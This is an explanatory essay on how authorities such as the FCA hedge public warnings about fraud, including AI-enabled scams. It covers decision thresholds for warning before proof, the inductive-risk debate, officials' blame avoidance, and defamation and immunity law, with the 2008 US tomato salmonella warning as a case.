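# Hedged official warnings and public protection from fast-moving AI threats

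## What an official warning is and what a hedge does to it

An official warning is a public statement by an authority that a danger exists or may exist, made so that people can protect themselves. Financial regulators warn about unlicensed firms, product-safety agencies about faulty goods and health departments about contaminated food. AI oversight bodies, meaning the public institutions that test or supervise AI systems or receive incident reports about them, now face the same task. Authorities often learn of a danger before they can prove it, and a wrong accusation can harm a firm and lead to a lawsuit. Officials therefore tend to hedge, which means weakening their claims with words such as "may", "reported" or "in some cases".

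The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms, uses both flat and hedged wording for businesses that lack its permission. In index entries of 18 and 19 June 2025, the FCA wrote of NivarioTrader, GrowWealth and several others that each "is not authorised or registered by the FCA". On its standard page for a single firm, which is undated but includes advice on payments since October 2024, the FCA first writes that the firm "may be providing or promoting financial services or products without our permission", then a few lines later states flatly that it "is not authorised by us".

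The two statements are claims about different things, not two degrees of confidence in one claim. FCA staff can check whether a firm is authorised by looking it up in the FCA's own register. To establish that the firm is doing business with people in the UK, somebody has to investigate its conduct, and asserting it accuses the firm of breaking the law. A reader deciding whether to send money learns most of what matters from the flat statement that the firm is unauthorised, because customers of such a firm cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim on the state-backed compensation scheme. The reader learns from "may be" that the FCA suspects something, but not whether it has one complaint or two hundred.

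Official warnings take several forms. An advisory mainly recommends an action, such as boiling tap water or installing a software patch, but does not require it. A recall notice is a request that people who own a particular product stop using it and return it, have it repaired or claim a refund. An entry on the FCA's Warning List names a firm. All of these are meant to prompt a protective action, which is anything a person does to avoid the harm, such as ending a call, returning the product or installing the patch.

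### From detection to protective action

Eight things have to happen between the first sign of a danger and a protective action.

1. Detect: someone notices the danger and the authority hears of it.
2. Verify: officials check whether the reports are true and whether they concern the same firm or product.
3. Clear: lawyers, senior officials and sometimes the firm itself go over the draft.
4. Publish: the warning goes out.
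5. Reach: people at risk come across it, often in a shortened version from a newspaper or a search engine.
6. Understand: they grasp what the danger is and whether it concerns them.
7. Believe: they accept it, perhaps against the firm's denial.
8. Act: they take the protective action while it can still help.

Delay builds up in the first four steps. Victims often detect fraud late. Many people who lost money to fake investments in 2025 found out only during routine checks of their portfolios, according to *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* by Report Fraud, the national service that takes such complaints. Verification can be faster than it used to be. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* records that the average time to review a report, decide whether to pass it to a police force and update the victim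 fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. Clearing involves choices as well as paperwork. When new rules on crypto advertising began in October 2023, the FCA said that not all firms of potential concern would go on the list "straight away", as quoted in Vixio's *FCA Issues 146 Warnings Over New Crypto Promotion Rules*.

Officials write most hedges while verifying and clearing a warning, but the effects come later, when readers try to understand the warning and decide whether to believe it. Some readers never see the hedge because reports of the warning leave it out. Kirui's (2025) summary of one warning, *FCA Issues Alert Over Unregistered Broker Using XTB Branding*, states that the firm "is offering" services without authorisation, where the FCA's standard page has "may be". Solicitors Journal's *FCA v HTX* states that a place on the Warning List "means that the company is operating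 without authorisation". A hedge omitted from such reports may still help the authority in court, but it does little to protect the firm.

An authority can often drop the "may" from a warning if it waits for more evidence, but waiting leaves fewer people to protect. If a hypothetical scam claims victims at a steady rate for 60 days, a hedged warning on day 10 can still reach 50 days' worth of victims, while an unhedged warning on day 40 can reach only 20 days' worth. The unhedged warning protects more people only if it persuades more than two and a half times as large a share of those it can reach. Experiments on wording could measure how much a hedge reduces belief in a warning.

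### What a hedge can qualify

"May be providing" leaves open whether the firm is doing this at all. In an older template, the FCA instead stated its belief and the basis for it. It wrote of a firm called NovaTrades that "we believe" it was carrying on regulated activities, "Based upon information we hold". Readers could not see that information, but they learned more than they do from "may", because they knew the regulator had some and had formed a view on it.

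Other hedges qualify scope: how many cases, where, or which people. On its current standard page, the FCA writes that the firm "may be targeting people in the UK", while in another version it writes that the firm "is targeting" them. A hedge about scope can make readers safer. On the search page for its Warning List, the FCA (2016, updated since) cautions that a firm missing from the list "may still be unauthorised or be a scam". Without that line, some people would assume that the FCA had cleared any firm not on the list.

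Doubt about who is responsible is a separate matter, and the FCA's September 2022 warning about FTX, a large crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, shows how an authority can hedge the wrong thing. The warning, preserved in Mondo Visione's *FTX Is Not Authorised Or Registered By The UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2022), is unhedged in its title but says in the text that FTX "may be providing" services in the UK. It also lists FTX's web address and three phone numbers. *The U.K.'s top financial regulator warned consumers against using FTX* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reports that an FTX spokesperson said the numbers were not the company's and that a scammer was probably impersonating it. The FCA had therefore hedged whether FTX was providing services in the UK, but not whose phone numbers these were, which was the point in dispute. The advice still held up, because FTX filed for bankruptcy two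 months later and anyone who had heeded the warning had no money there to lose. The FCA's *Information for FTX customers* confirmed that it had never regulated the exchange.

The FCA drops the hedge when it warns about clone firms, which are fraudsters posing as a licensed business, and it identifies the culprit as far as it can. In one such warning, it writes "Fraudsters are using the following details to scam people", then gives the genuine firm's details and clears a third company whose name the fraudsters had also used. The FCA may be this blunt because it has good evidence, since staff can compare the clone's details with the register. It may also be because an anonymous fraudster is unlikely to sue.

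Lastly, an authority can hedge the advice. In 2022 the FCA told people why they "should be wary of dealing with" FTX. Its current page reads "You should avoid dealing with this firm", directly after the sentence with "may be". This combination is sensible because a customer loses little by passing over one unlicensed broker when licensed ones are available. Firm advice can therefore be right even when the fact is in doubt.

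### Calibrated and legal hedges

A calibrated hedge tells readers how strong the authority's evidence is. A legal hedge is there to reduce legal exposure, and it can make a statement weaker than the evidence warrants. Suppose a regulator holds forty complaints about a broker, and bank records that bear most of them out. It could publish either of these sentences:

- Calibrated: "Forty customers report that this broker took their deposits and stopped answering; bank records support most of the reports, and the broker has not yet replied to us."
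- Legal: "This broker may in some cases be providing services in a manner inconsistent with applicable requirements."

Both sentences are true, and neither calls the broker a fraud. But a reader of the legal version cannot tell this broker from one with a single disputed complaint.

In real warnings, the two are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Chmiel (2023) reports in *FCA Targets 143 Entities, including Major Crypto Exchanges Huobi and KuCoin* that the FCA listed the crypto exchange Huobi, now called HTX, as a firm that "may be promoting" financial services without permission, and used the same sentence for its rival KuCoin. When the FCA announced court proceedings against HTX in February 2026, it omitted the "may" and said it had "previously warned about HTX's illegal promotion of crypto services".

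The hedge in HTX's warning can be read charitably as reasonable doubt. CMS's *Global cryptoexchange sued by UK regulator for breaching financial promotions rules* gives 8 October 2023 as the date HTX went on the list. The regime took effect that day, so any breach was only hours old. The stronger evidence that CMS describes, such as HTX's acceptance of British photo ID and 4.6 million visits from the UK, belongs to the later court claim. Still, when an authority uses one template for every firm, it applies the same "may" whether it has a lot of evidence or a little, so the hedge is not calibrated, whatever the drafters intended.

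### False alarms and missed warnings

An authority that has to decide whether to warn before it has proof can make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that proves absent or far smaller than stated. A missed warning is one the authority never gave, or gave too late to help. The warning threshold is the probability of danger above which warning now is better than waiting.

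False alarms and missed warnings harm different people. A false alarm first harms the firm it names. Solicitors Journal notes that a listing is likely to cost the firm business, which is why the FCA does not list firms lightly. Customers who gave up a sound product lose a little too. The authority may be held liable in court unless it has immunity, a rule that shields an authority or its officials from being sued for certain acts, and people may dismiss its next warning. A missed warning harms the people who would have acted on it. Nobody knows in advance who they are, and few of them will ever trace their loss to a warning that a regulator did not publish. A wrongly accused firm, by contrast, knows within the day and has lawyers. Officials who draft warnings can therefore expect to hear much more about false alarms than about missed warnings, and legal hedges are a natural response.

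Publishing early with a hedge avoids the choice between risking a false alarm and risking a missed warning only if readers notice the hedge and act anyway. If they miss the hedge and the warning proves wrong, the firm suffers the full harm of a false alarm. If the hedge persuades them to do nothing, the effect on them is the same as a missed warning.

The same two errors appear in AI policy as the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) explains that governments may entrench poor measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for fuller evidence. Xavier recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly and revising as more evidence comes in. The article does not test this framework, and it covers controls on AI rather than public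 warnings. But the advice seems to suit warnings even better, because a regulator can correct a web page far more quickly than a parliament can amend a law.

### How AI scams shorten the time to act

Lead time is the time people have to act between a warning's arrival and the harm. AI can shorten it by speeding up the fraud and delaying the warning. Fraudsters who can generate a website, a cloned voice or a celebrity endorsement on demand need less time to reach their victims. Victims take longer to recognise the deception, so the authority hears of it later. The UK government's National Assessment Centre lists generative AI among the tools criminals are using to lower the barriers to committing fraud. Unauthorised firms also change their names often, and the authority has to detect each new name before it can warn about it. The FCA issued 36 warnings in one week, according to EconoTimes'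 *U.K. FCA Issues 36 Warnings on Unauthorized and Clone Firms*, published on 4 December 2026. Some people see a warning only after the harm. Report Fraud describes a victim who invested after watching what looked like a celebrity's endorsement on social media. The fraudsters showed the victim a platform with apparent profits and urged further investment, and the victim only later came across warnings that the video was probably AI-generated.

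In November 2026 the FCA said that reports of investment fraud mentioning suspected use of AI had risen from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, and that investment fraud victims lost £28,188 on average, according to the text of the release in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. That average covers all victims of investment fraud, with or without AI. For the AI cases, Report Fraud says total reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, or about £10,000 a report. It also describes the 956 more broadly than the FCA does, as all reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, with investment fraud the largest group.

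Reports also don't measure prevalence, or how common the fraud is. A victim has to discover the fraud, suspect AI, and report both. The count therefore misses people who never guessed that a voice was synthetic, and it includes people who blame AI for an ordinary forgery. Public talk about deepfakes could raise the number without any increase in fraud, and so could the switch to a new reporting service in December 2025. The 956 reports that mention AI come to roughly 3 per cent at most of the 34,673 investment fraud reports that the City of London Police counted in calendar 2025. A fivefold rise within one year is still hard to explain by reporting habits alone, but the figures don't show how much of it is new fraud, and they don't directly measure lead time.

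Exposure appears to be far more common than reports of it. An FCA survey (2026) found that a third of UK adults believed they had seen an investment promotion that used AI in the past year. More than half of under-35s believed they had, and 74% of under-35s thought they could spot an AI investment scam. Actuarial Post reports that only 38% of under-35s said they would check that a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of over-65s. Many younger investors will not see a warning on the FCA's list before they pay, however well it is worded.

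## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to warn

Suppose a regulator suspects an investment firm of fraud and needs another week to be sure. It can warn the public today or wait for proof. The better choice depends on how likely the fraud is, how much people would lose during that week and how much damage a mistaken warning would do. The regulator can calculate its warning threshold if it has an estimate of each.

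### The formula

Let p be the probability, on today's evidence, that the danger is real. Let B be the loss that a warning today would prevent during the wait for proof. Let C be the total loss that a false alarm would cause the firm, its customers and the authority.

If the authority warns today and the danger is real, people are better off by B than if it had waited. If the danger is not real, the warning costs C. On average, then, warning today beats waiting when

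p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by B + C gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If a warning would prevent as much harm as a false alarm would cause, an authority should warn when the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. If a warning would prevent nine times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, the threshold is 10%. An authority that puts the probability just above 10% should then warn, even though the warning will probably turn out to be wrong.

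Meteorologists have long used a close relative of this rule, the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to 1922. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. The villagers pay a cost C whenever they run to help, whether or not there is a wolf, and suffer a loss L if a wolf comes and they stay at home. The boy should therefore shout when p exceeds C/L. This matches the earlier threshold because villagers who respond to a real wolf save L but still pay C, so B is L − C. Roulston and Smith price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600, which gives a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the boy's warnings could still benefit the village if up to nine in ten were false alarms.

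Weather services have more than two options. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) extend the method to any number of warning levels in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*. The forecaster assigns a loss to every combination of warning and weather, then issues the warning with the lowest expected loss.

The simple formula's most important assumption is that by the end of the wait the authority will know whether the danger is real, and will warn if it is. B then covers only what people lose through the delay. If the investigation is unlikely to settle the question, the alternative to warning now may be never warning at all, and B should include every loss that a warning would ever prevent. The formula also assumes that warning of a real danger harms nobody whose losses count in the calculation, that an early warning does not spoil the investigation,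 and that B and C are in the same units.

### A worked example

A hypothetical investment scheme may be a fraud. If it is, investors lose £200,000 on the first day, and daily losses double every three days. A warning would prevent a fifth of the losses. A false alarm would cost £500,000, mostly in business lost by an honest firm.

Doubling every three days means growth of about 26% a day. Over a six-day wait, losses total £2.31 million, so B is a fifth of that, or about £0.46 million. The threshold is 0.5 / (0.46 + 0.5), or 52%. Over a 12-day wait, losses total £11.5 million, B is about £2.31 million and the threshold falls to 18%. A regulator that puts the probability of fraud at 40% should wait if proof is six days away and warn if it is 12 days away, even though the evidence is the same.

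The calculation assumes that a false alarm costs the same however long it lasts, which favours early warning. An honest firm would probably lose more business in 12 days under suspicion than in six. If a 12-day false alarm cost £1 million instead, the threshold would be 30%, still well below 52%, because losses from the fraud double every few days while the firm's losses grow steadily.

Investigations also overrun. Suppose the regulator waits at 40%, and three days later its investigators have learned nothing and need six more days. Investors would by now be losing £400,000 a day, so B for the next six days is twice what it was at the start. The threshold has therefore dropped to 35%, and the regulator should now warn. An authority that calculates the threshold once and then keeps extending the deadline can wait far longer than its own figures justify.

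The share of losses that a warning prevents is probably the least certain input. If it is a tenth rather than a fifth, the six-day threshold rises to 68%. A fifth may well be optimistic for a notice on a regulator's website, because few younger investors say they would check whether a firm is authorised.

### What a hedge does to the threshold

A hedge changes both sides of the calculation. Some people who would have acted on a clear warning will not act on a hedged one, and some customers who would have left an innocent firm will stay. Let b be the share of the benefit that survives the hedge, and c the share of the false-alarm cost that survives it. A hedged warning beats waiting when

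p > cC / (bB + cC)

This threshold is lower than the one for a clear warning only if c is smaller than b, meaning that the hedge reduces the harm to a wrongly accused firm by a larger proportion than it reduces protective action by people in danger.

At higher probabilities the authority does better to drop the hedge. A clear warning beats a hedged one when

p > (1 − c)C / ((1 − b)B + (1 − c)C)

Suppose that a hedge keeps 80% of the benefit and only 40% of the false-alarm cost, so b = 0.8 and c = 0.4. For the invented scheme, the best choices are then:

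| Wait for proof | Loss prevented (B) | Threshold with no hedge available | Hedged warning is best | Clear warning is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | £0.15m | 76% | 62% to 91% | above 91% |
| 6 days | £0.46m | 52% | 35% to 76% | above 76% |
| 12 days | £2.31m | 18% | 10% to 39% | above 39% |

With a six-day wait and a 60% chance of fraud, the hedged warning is worth about £142,000 on average and the clear one £77,000. The hedged warning protects investors somewhat less, but the reduction in expected harm to a firm with a 40% chance of being honest outweighs that loss.

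A hedge with b and c both at 0.5 is never the best choice. Its threshold is 52%, the same as for a clear warning, and above that level it does half as much good. Any hedge with b and c equal and below one also leaves the threshold unchanged and does less good above it. Real hedges could be worse. If news reports drop the "may", the hedge does little to protect the firm but still puts off some readers of the original, so c could be larger than b, which would raise the threshold. Whether hedging helps therefore depends on how readers respond, which officials cannot judge from how cautious a sentence sounds.

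### Inductive risk

In the calculation so far, the evidence, which determines p, has been separate from the costs. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether anyone can keep the two separate. The dispute concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot separate accepting a hypothesis from making value judgments. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the importance, "in the typically ethical sense", of making a mistake (quoted in Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*). On this view, accepting that a toy is safe requires more evidence than accepting that it is blue.

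Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument from the final verdict to the steps before it. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dose, so researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a laxer one does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better experiment, for example one with more animals. False positives lead to needless regulation and false negatives leave people exposed to a poison, so Douglas concludes that researchers should weigh those consequences when choosing the standard.

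One objection is that scientists should leave weighing the risks to whoever uses their results. Douglas replies that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them. Officials also never see many of the choices made inside a study, so they cannot weigh the risks of those choices themselves. Similarly, a junior investigator at a regulator who discards complaints that lack bank records has set a standard of proof, and the director who reads the summary may not know it.

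### Can hedging remove the problem?

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, finds this reasoning strong except for the premise that scientists must either assert or reject a plain claim such as "dioxins cause cancer". They can instead assert something weaker, by reporting a range, stating that an outcome is possible on present knowledge, or making a finding conditional on a stated assumption. If the weaker claim is still doubtful, they can weaken it further, until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Betz argues that the remaining risk of error then doesn't matter in practice, so scientists don't have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process up to a full probability distribution, and recommends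 a kind of statement for each.

Douglas had anticipated this reply in a 2009 book, where she argued that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz accepts this for some estimates but not all, because a scientist who says "we do not know how large this effect is" takes very little risk of being mistaken.

Betz seems right about assertions, but when an authority publishes one, the publication itself has consequences. Suppose a regulator has one complaint about a broker and writes, "It is possible, on what we know, that this broker is a fraud." The sentence is true beyond reasonable doubt. It is also true of many honest brokers, and publishing it could ruin some of them. The sentence's certainty doesn't help the regulator decide which brokers to publish it about. Hedging removes the risk of stating a falsehood, but a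 false alarm still costs c times C, and c is not zero.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues point out in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, an earlier draft of their study, that not issuing a warning is also a decision and may have dire consequences. The climate scientist in Betz's account can give a hedged finding to a politician, who then makes the choice. But a regulator that issues its own warnings can pass the finding only to the public, which means publishing it.

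Betz's advice is still useful inside the authority. Investigators can estimate p as honestly as possible and report what they do not know, while other officials set B and C and make the decision. This division guards against counting the harm twice. If investigators raise p because the possible losses are terrible, and officials then apply a low threshold for the same reason, the authority will warn too readily. Roulston and Smith recommend a similar separation in weather forecasting. Forecasters who give a probability let users apply their own costs, instead of making assumptions about those costs to give a flat yes or no.

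Betz leaves open whether heavily hedged advice works. In a footnote, he agrees that if such advice led to worse decisions, or people ignored it, that would be a reason in itself not to give it. He adds that the critics who raise this worry offer no detailed evidence, and he calls for research. For a warning, the worry is that b might be low, because a statement can be certain and free of value judgements but still not help someone who is about to transfer their savings.

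Later philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Richard Jeffrey's 1956 answer that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses at all. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the argument from inductive risk outright. They hold that science can set its thresholds by its own standards and that bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking. But they distinguish judging evidence for scientific purposes from judging it for a practical decision. Deciding whether to publish a warning is a practical decision, so an authority can accept their view of science and still weigh the consequences of error.

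### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up financial losses regardless of who bears them, so a pound of a pensioner's savings counts the same as a pound of a large firm's turnover. An authority may reasonably object to this and give investors' losses more weight, which lowers the threshold, but it should then disclose the weight. Deaths and injuries are harder to include because someone has to put them on the same scale as a firm's lost sales.

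The right false-alarm rate also depends on whether an authority wants to limit average losses or extreme ones. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The warning system should raise false alarms on 8% of safe days to minimize average losses over 30 days, but on 23% to limit losses in an exceptionally bad month. An authority mainly concerned with avoiding catastrophe should therefore accept more false alarms than the formula recommends.

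Repeated false alarms may justify a higher threshold for warning if they make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who comply with warnings rises in step with the threshold for issuing them. If forecasts of every probability are equally common and protection costs little, the best threshold is then about 58%, compared with near zero under the simple rule. But they chose this relationship for its simplicity and describe the real one as poorly understood. When dangers are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5%.

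Officials often cannot put a single number on p. A weather service can check its forecasts against years of observations. It needs to, because the raw computer forecasts in the data that Economou and colleagues studied overstated the probability of the heaviest rain. A body that receives its first report of a new kind of AI-enabled fraud has no such record, and may be able to say only that p lies between 20% and 60%. That range can be enough to decide whether to warn. For the invented scheme with no hedge available, the whole range lies above the threshold for a 12-day wait and below the threshold for a three-day wait. The authority needs a better estimate only for the six-day wait, where the threshold is 52%. It could then look for the evidence that would narrow the range fastest, instead of trying to prove the entire case.

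Fraudsters, unlike storms, can change their behaviour in response to a warning. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, a study of policy against terrorism, note that game theory can model how attackers change their strategy in response to the government's. Suppose the fraudsters in the invented scheme adopt a new name two days after the warning, and the warning doesn't help anyone they approach under the new name. A fifth of two days' losses is only £90,000, so the threshold for naming the firm rises to 85%. An early warning can also prompt fraudsters to destroy records or move money before investigators reach it. However, fraudsters lose time and customers when they change names, and the calculation doesn't include this benefit of the warning.

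### Why officials may wait too long

The formula gives the best threshold for the public as a whole, but the officials who apply it face different losses. Economou and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical loss tables for rain warnings in Devon, one for an ordinary user and one for a forecaster concerned about reputation. In both tables, the loss from heavy rain with no warning is 100. The loss from a red warning followed by hardly any rain is 25 for the user and 70 for the forecaster. With these tables and the available forecasts, the best rule for the user includes red warnings, while the best rule for the forecaster never does. The UK Met Office's automated tool, which used no explicit loss table, produced results much like the forecaster's rule, with one red warning in the winter of 2013–14. Human forecasters made the final decisions, so this does not show that the public received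 too few red warnings.

The same numbers can be applied to a simple choice between a red warning and no warning, when the rain will be either very light or very heavy. The user would want a red warning once the chance of heavy rain reached 25%, but the forecaster would issue one only from 41%. In the invented fraud case, an official might feel the full harm of a false alarm but only a quarter of the benefit of an early warning, because missed warnings bring so few complaints. With a six-day wait, that official's threshold for warning would be 81%, compared with 52% for the public. The official could delay in good faith, because one more check always looks like diligence.

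*Perceived blame risk and innovative behavior among Chinese grassroots civil servants* cites earlier studies finding that officials who see a higher risk of blame are more likely to adopt strategies for avoiding it. In WYSO's *To dodge blame officials prepare public for worst* (2011), McGraw says that people are not outraged by an exaggerated warning in the way they are when officials tell them it is safe to stay and their house is then destroyed. Officials who expect that reaction have reason to avoid blame by warning early and often rather than waiting.

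Whether officials tend to warn too early or too late probably depends on which mistake is more visible. When a storm hits a town without warning, everyone knows who failed to warn, and a false alarm about a storm doesn't harm a named company. With a suspected fraud or a faulty product, the false alarm is more visible. Delay is therefore a greater danger in consumer protection than in weather forecasting, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

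People also assign blame based more on how upsetting an event is than on how likely it was. McGraw and colleagues asked 111 students how much they would blame the US government for failing to stop various attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.5 for attacks with a hijacked aeroplane and 2.9 for attacks with a truck bomb, although the students thought the truck bomb more likely. Their ratings of blame and likelihood were almost unrelated. In further experiments, stressing how unlikely an attack had been did not reduce the blame. An official who correctly decided not to warn about a 5% risk can thus expect little sympathy if the danger turns out to be real and dramatic, whereas slow losses to an unlicensed broker create much less pressure.

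People may also change their minds about which error is worse. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) asked participants which mistake in a system of punishments they would rather address. In one experiment, 53% of those considering future mistakes chose to prevent guilty people from escaping punishment. Among those considering past mistakes, only 13% chose to correct that kind, and the rest preferred to help people who had been wrongly punished. Although a warning is not a punishment, it can feel like one to the firm it names. If the comparison holds, a regulator could have public support for a policy of early warnings and lose it as soon as the first wrongly named firm gets news coverage.

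Some officials act early anyway. *Local responses to the threats of dramatic crises* (2026) describes how the authorities in Ravenna, Italy, ordered evacuations at a yellow alert, although the city's plan reserved that step for a later stage. They accepted that residents might criticise them if the evacuations proved unnecessary.

Economou and colleagues argue that an agency should quantify the losses it weighs when deciding whether to warn, and submit those figures to outside scrutiny. Anyone could then check whether the agency had set its threshold to suit the people at risk or to protect its own reputation. If a reasonable warning turned out to be wrong, officials could defend it by showing that they had followed a rule published in advance.

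## Checking what the law allows an authority to say

US federal agencies almost never have to pay for libel, however bluntly they write. The common explanation that the threat of libel suits forces authorities to write "may" in their warnings is therefore mostly wrong for these agencies. It is mostly wrong for the FCA too. It is more accurate for Germany, where a state has paid for a careless warning, and most accurate for researchers outside government.

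### Defamation and the defences to it

Defamation is publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. Truth is a defence. In England the publisher must prove that the statement was substantially true, whereas in the US a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that it was false.

Privilege protects a statement because of the occasion, even if the statement is false. Absolute privilege, which covers what a witness says in court, applies whatever the speaker's motive. Qualified privilege, which covers an employer's reference, fails if the speaker acted with malice. Immunity protects the speaker rather than the statement, and often ends a case before anyone examines whether the statement was true.

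A hedge doesn't prevent a libel claim, but it can change what the publisher has to prove. In *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), the English Court of Appeal distinguished between alleging that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. Adding "may" can move a statement from guilt to suspicion, but the publisher still has to show that the suspicion was reasonable. Writing "customers report that" is little help by itself, because English courts treat people who repeat an accusation much as if they had made it. So a publisher accusing a broker on the strength of forty complaints would also need supporting evidence, such as bank records.

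Calibrated hedges are therefore safer in court than they may look, because the publisher claims about as much as it can prove. A judge can more easily interpret a vague phrase such as "may in some cases" as an accusation that the evidence does not support.

### Who a company can sue over a US federal warning

A company harmed by a federal warning could try suing the official who issued it. In *Barr v. Matteo* (1959), two employees of a federal rent-control office sued its acting director for libel over a press release announcing that he would suspend them. The Supreme Court held that the director was immune despite the employees' allegation of malice, because the release was within the "outer perimeter" of his duties. The Court narrowed this immunity in 1988, but later that year Congress passed the Westfall Act, which gave officials broader protection. If the Attorney General certifies that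 an official was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the official as defendant. Courts can review the certification, so an official who attacks a company for private reasons may still be personally liable.

The company would then be suing the federal government, which it can do only with the government's consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, mainly for harm caused by employees' negligence. The Act excludes claims arising from libel, slander, misrepresentation, deceit and interference with contracts. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that the official remains immune even if an exclusion leaves the claimant with nobody to sue.

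The company might try to avoid the libel exclusion by alleging that the agency investigated negligently, but the Act also excludes claims based on "discretionary functions", which are decisions that call for judgement about public policy. A federal agency can therefore usually defeat a damages claim over a warning, whether the company alleges libel or negligence. Congress can still restrict what an agency publishes, as it did for product warnings in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. State and local officials have their own immunities, which vary by state.

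### The 2008 tomato warning

A mistaken food warning in 2008, described by Judge Wilkinson (2016) in *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America*, tested how far this protection goes. On 22 May 2008, New Mexico's health department told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, that several residents had caught a rare strain of salmonella. Similar reports soon came from Texas. CDC staff interviewed patients and found a strong statistical link between the illness and eating raw tomatoes, which had caused salmonella outbreaks before. They told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food, that tomatoes were the leading hypothesis.

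By 1 June the CDC was investigating 87 cases in nine states. The FDA warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas that the outbreak was probably linked to tomatoes, but said it did not know their exact type or source. By 6 June there were 145 cases in 16 states, and 23 people had gone to hospital. The next day the FDA warned the whole country against certain types of raw red tomato. It listed seven US states, including South Carolina, and several countries as sources of tomatoes with no known link to the outbreak. News reports left out the list, and FDA officials who spoke about the outbreak didn't mention any safe tomatoes either.

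Over the next month, CDC investigators traced the strain to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico, and the FDA withdrew its warning. By then the authorities had linked 1,220 infections in 42 states and the District of Columbia to the outbreak. The FDA had wrongly warned about tomatoes and failed to warn about peppers, so shoppers who gave up tomatoes could go on eating the food that was making people ill.

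Seaside Farm had harvested tomatoes in South Carolina while the warning was in force. In May 2011 it sued the government for negligence, claiming the warning had reduced the value of its crop by $15,036,293.95. The farm argued that the warning was too broad and the evidence too weak. It pointed out that no tomato in the United States ever tested positive for the strain, and that the FDA had not tested samples before warning. It also alleged that the FDA had left out evidence pointing to Mexico for political reasons.

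The appeal court did not decide whether any of these criticisms was right. It first asked whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what the FDA had to do, and found that none did. The food safety statute lets the agency publish information when, in its opinion, there is an imminent danger to health. Seaside cited FDA manuals that listed "essential steps", but the judges found that the manuals left the agency considerable discretion. They also doubted that an informal manual could override a power that Congress had granted.

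The court then asked whether a food warning is the kind of decision that involves weighing public policy. Wilkinson concluded that it plainly is, because officials must judge conflicting evidence and weigh the danger to health against the economic damage. That ended the case, since the exclusion applies even when an agency abuses its discretion. Without the exclusion, he wrote, companies would sue the FDA over any warning that was less than perfectly accurate, and patients would sue over any delay.

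The ruling covers both the timing and the content of warnings, so the FDA's hedges didn't affect the outcome. The list of safe states could have helped growers in South Carolina if reporters had passed it on, but the agency would have won without it. The manuals are relevant to the proposal by Economou and colleagues that agencies disclose how they decide when to warn. An agency that put its warning threshold in a binding regulation and then broke it could lose this protection, so publishing the threshold as guidance would be safer.

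The FDA still faced a long case despite its immunity. The appeal court ruled five and a half years after Seaside sued. By then the parties had spent three years arguing over evidence, and the government had produced more than 25,000 pages of documents. An official who has been through such a case may hedge the next warning, even though the government won.

### Why the growers got no compensation

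Other tomato growers argued instead that the FDA had in effect taken their crop by destroying its value. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The property law blog inversecondemnation describes how the growers lost in *DiMare Fresh v. United States* (2015). A lower court had dismissed their claim because the warning had no legal effect on their property. The appeal court rejected that reasoning, since an agency can sometimes take property without a formal order, but still ruled against the growers. The FDA had not imposed a quarantine or ordered a recall, and the growers remained free to sell their tomatoes, though consumers had chosen not to buy them. The judges noted that any official information about a product is bound to affect demand for it.

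The court told the growers to ask Congress if they wanted a way to hold agencies responsible for such mistakes. Their grievance is reasonable, because the public benefits from early warnings but one industry pays when a warning is wrong. The milder measure left them without compensation, whereas a compulsory one might have given them a stronger legal claim.

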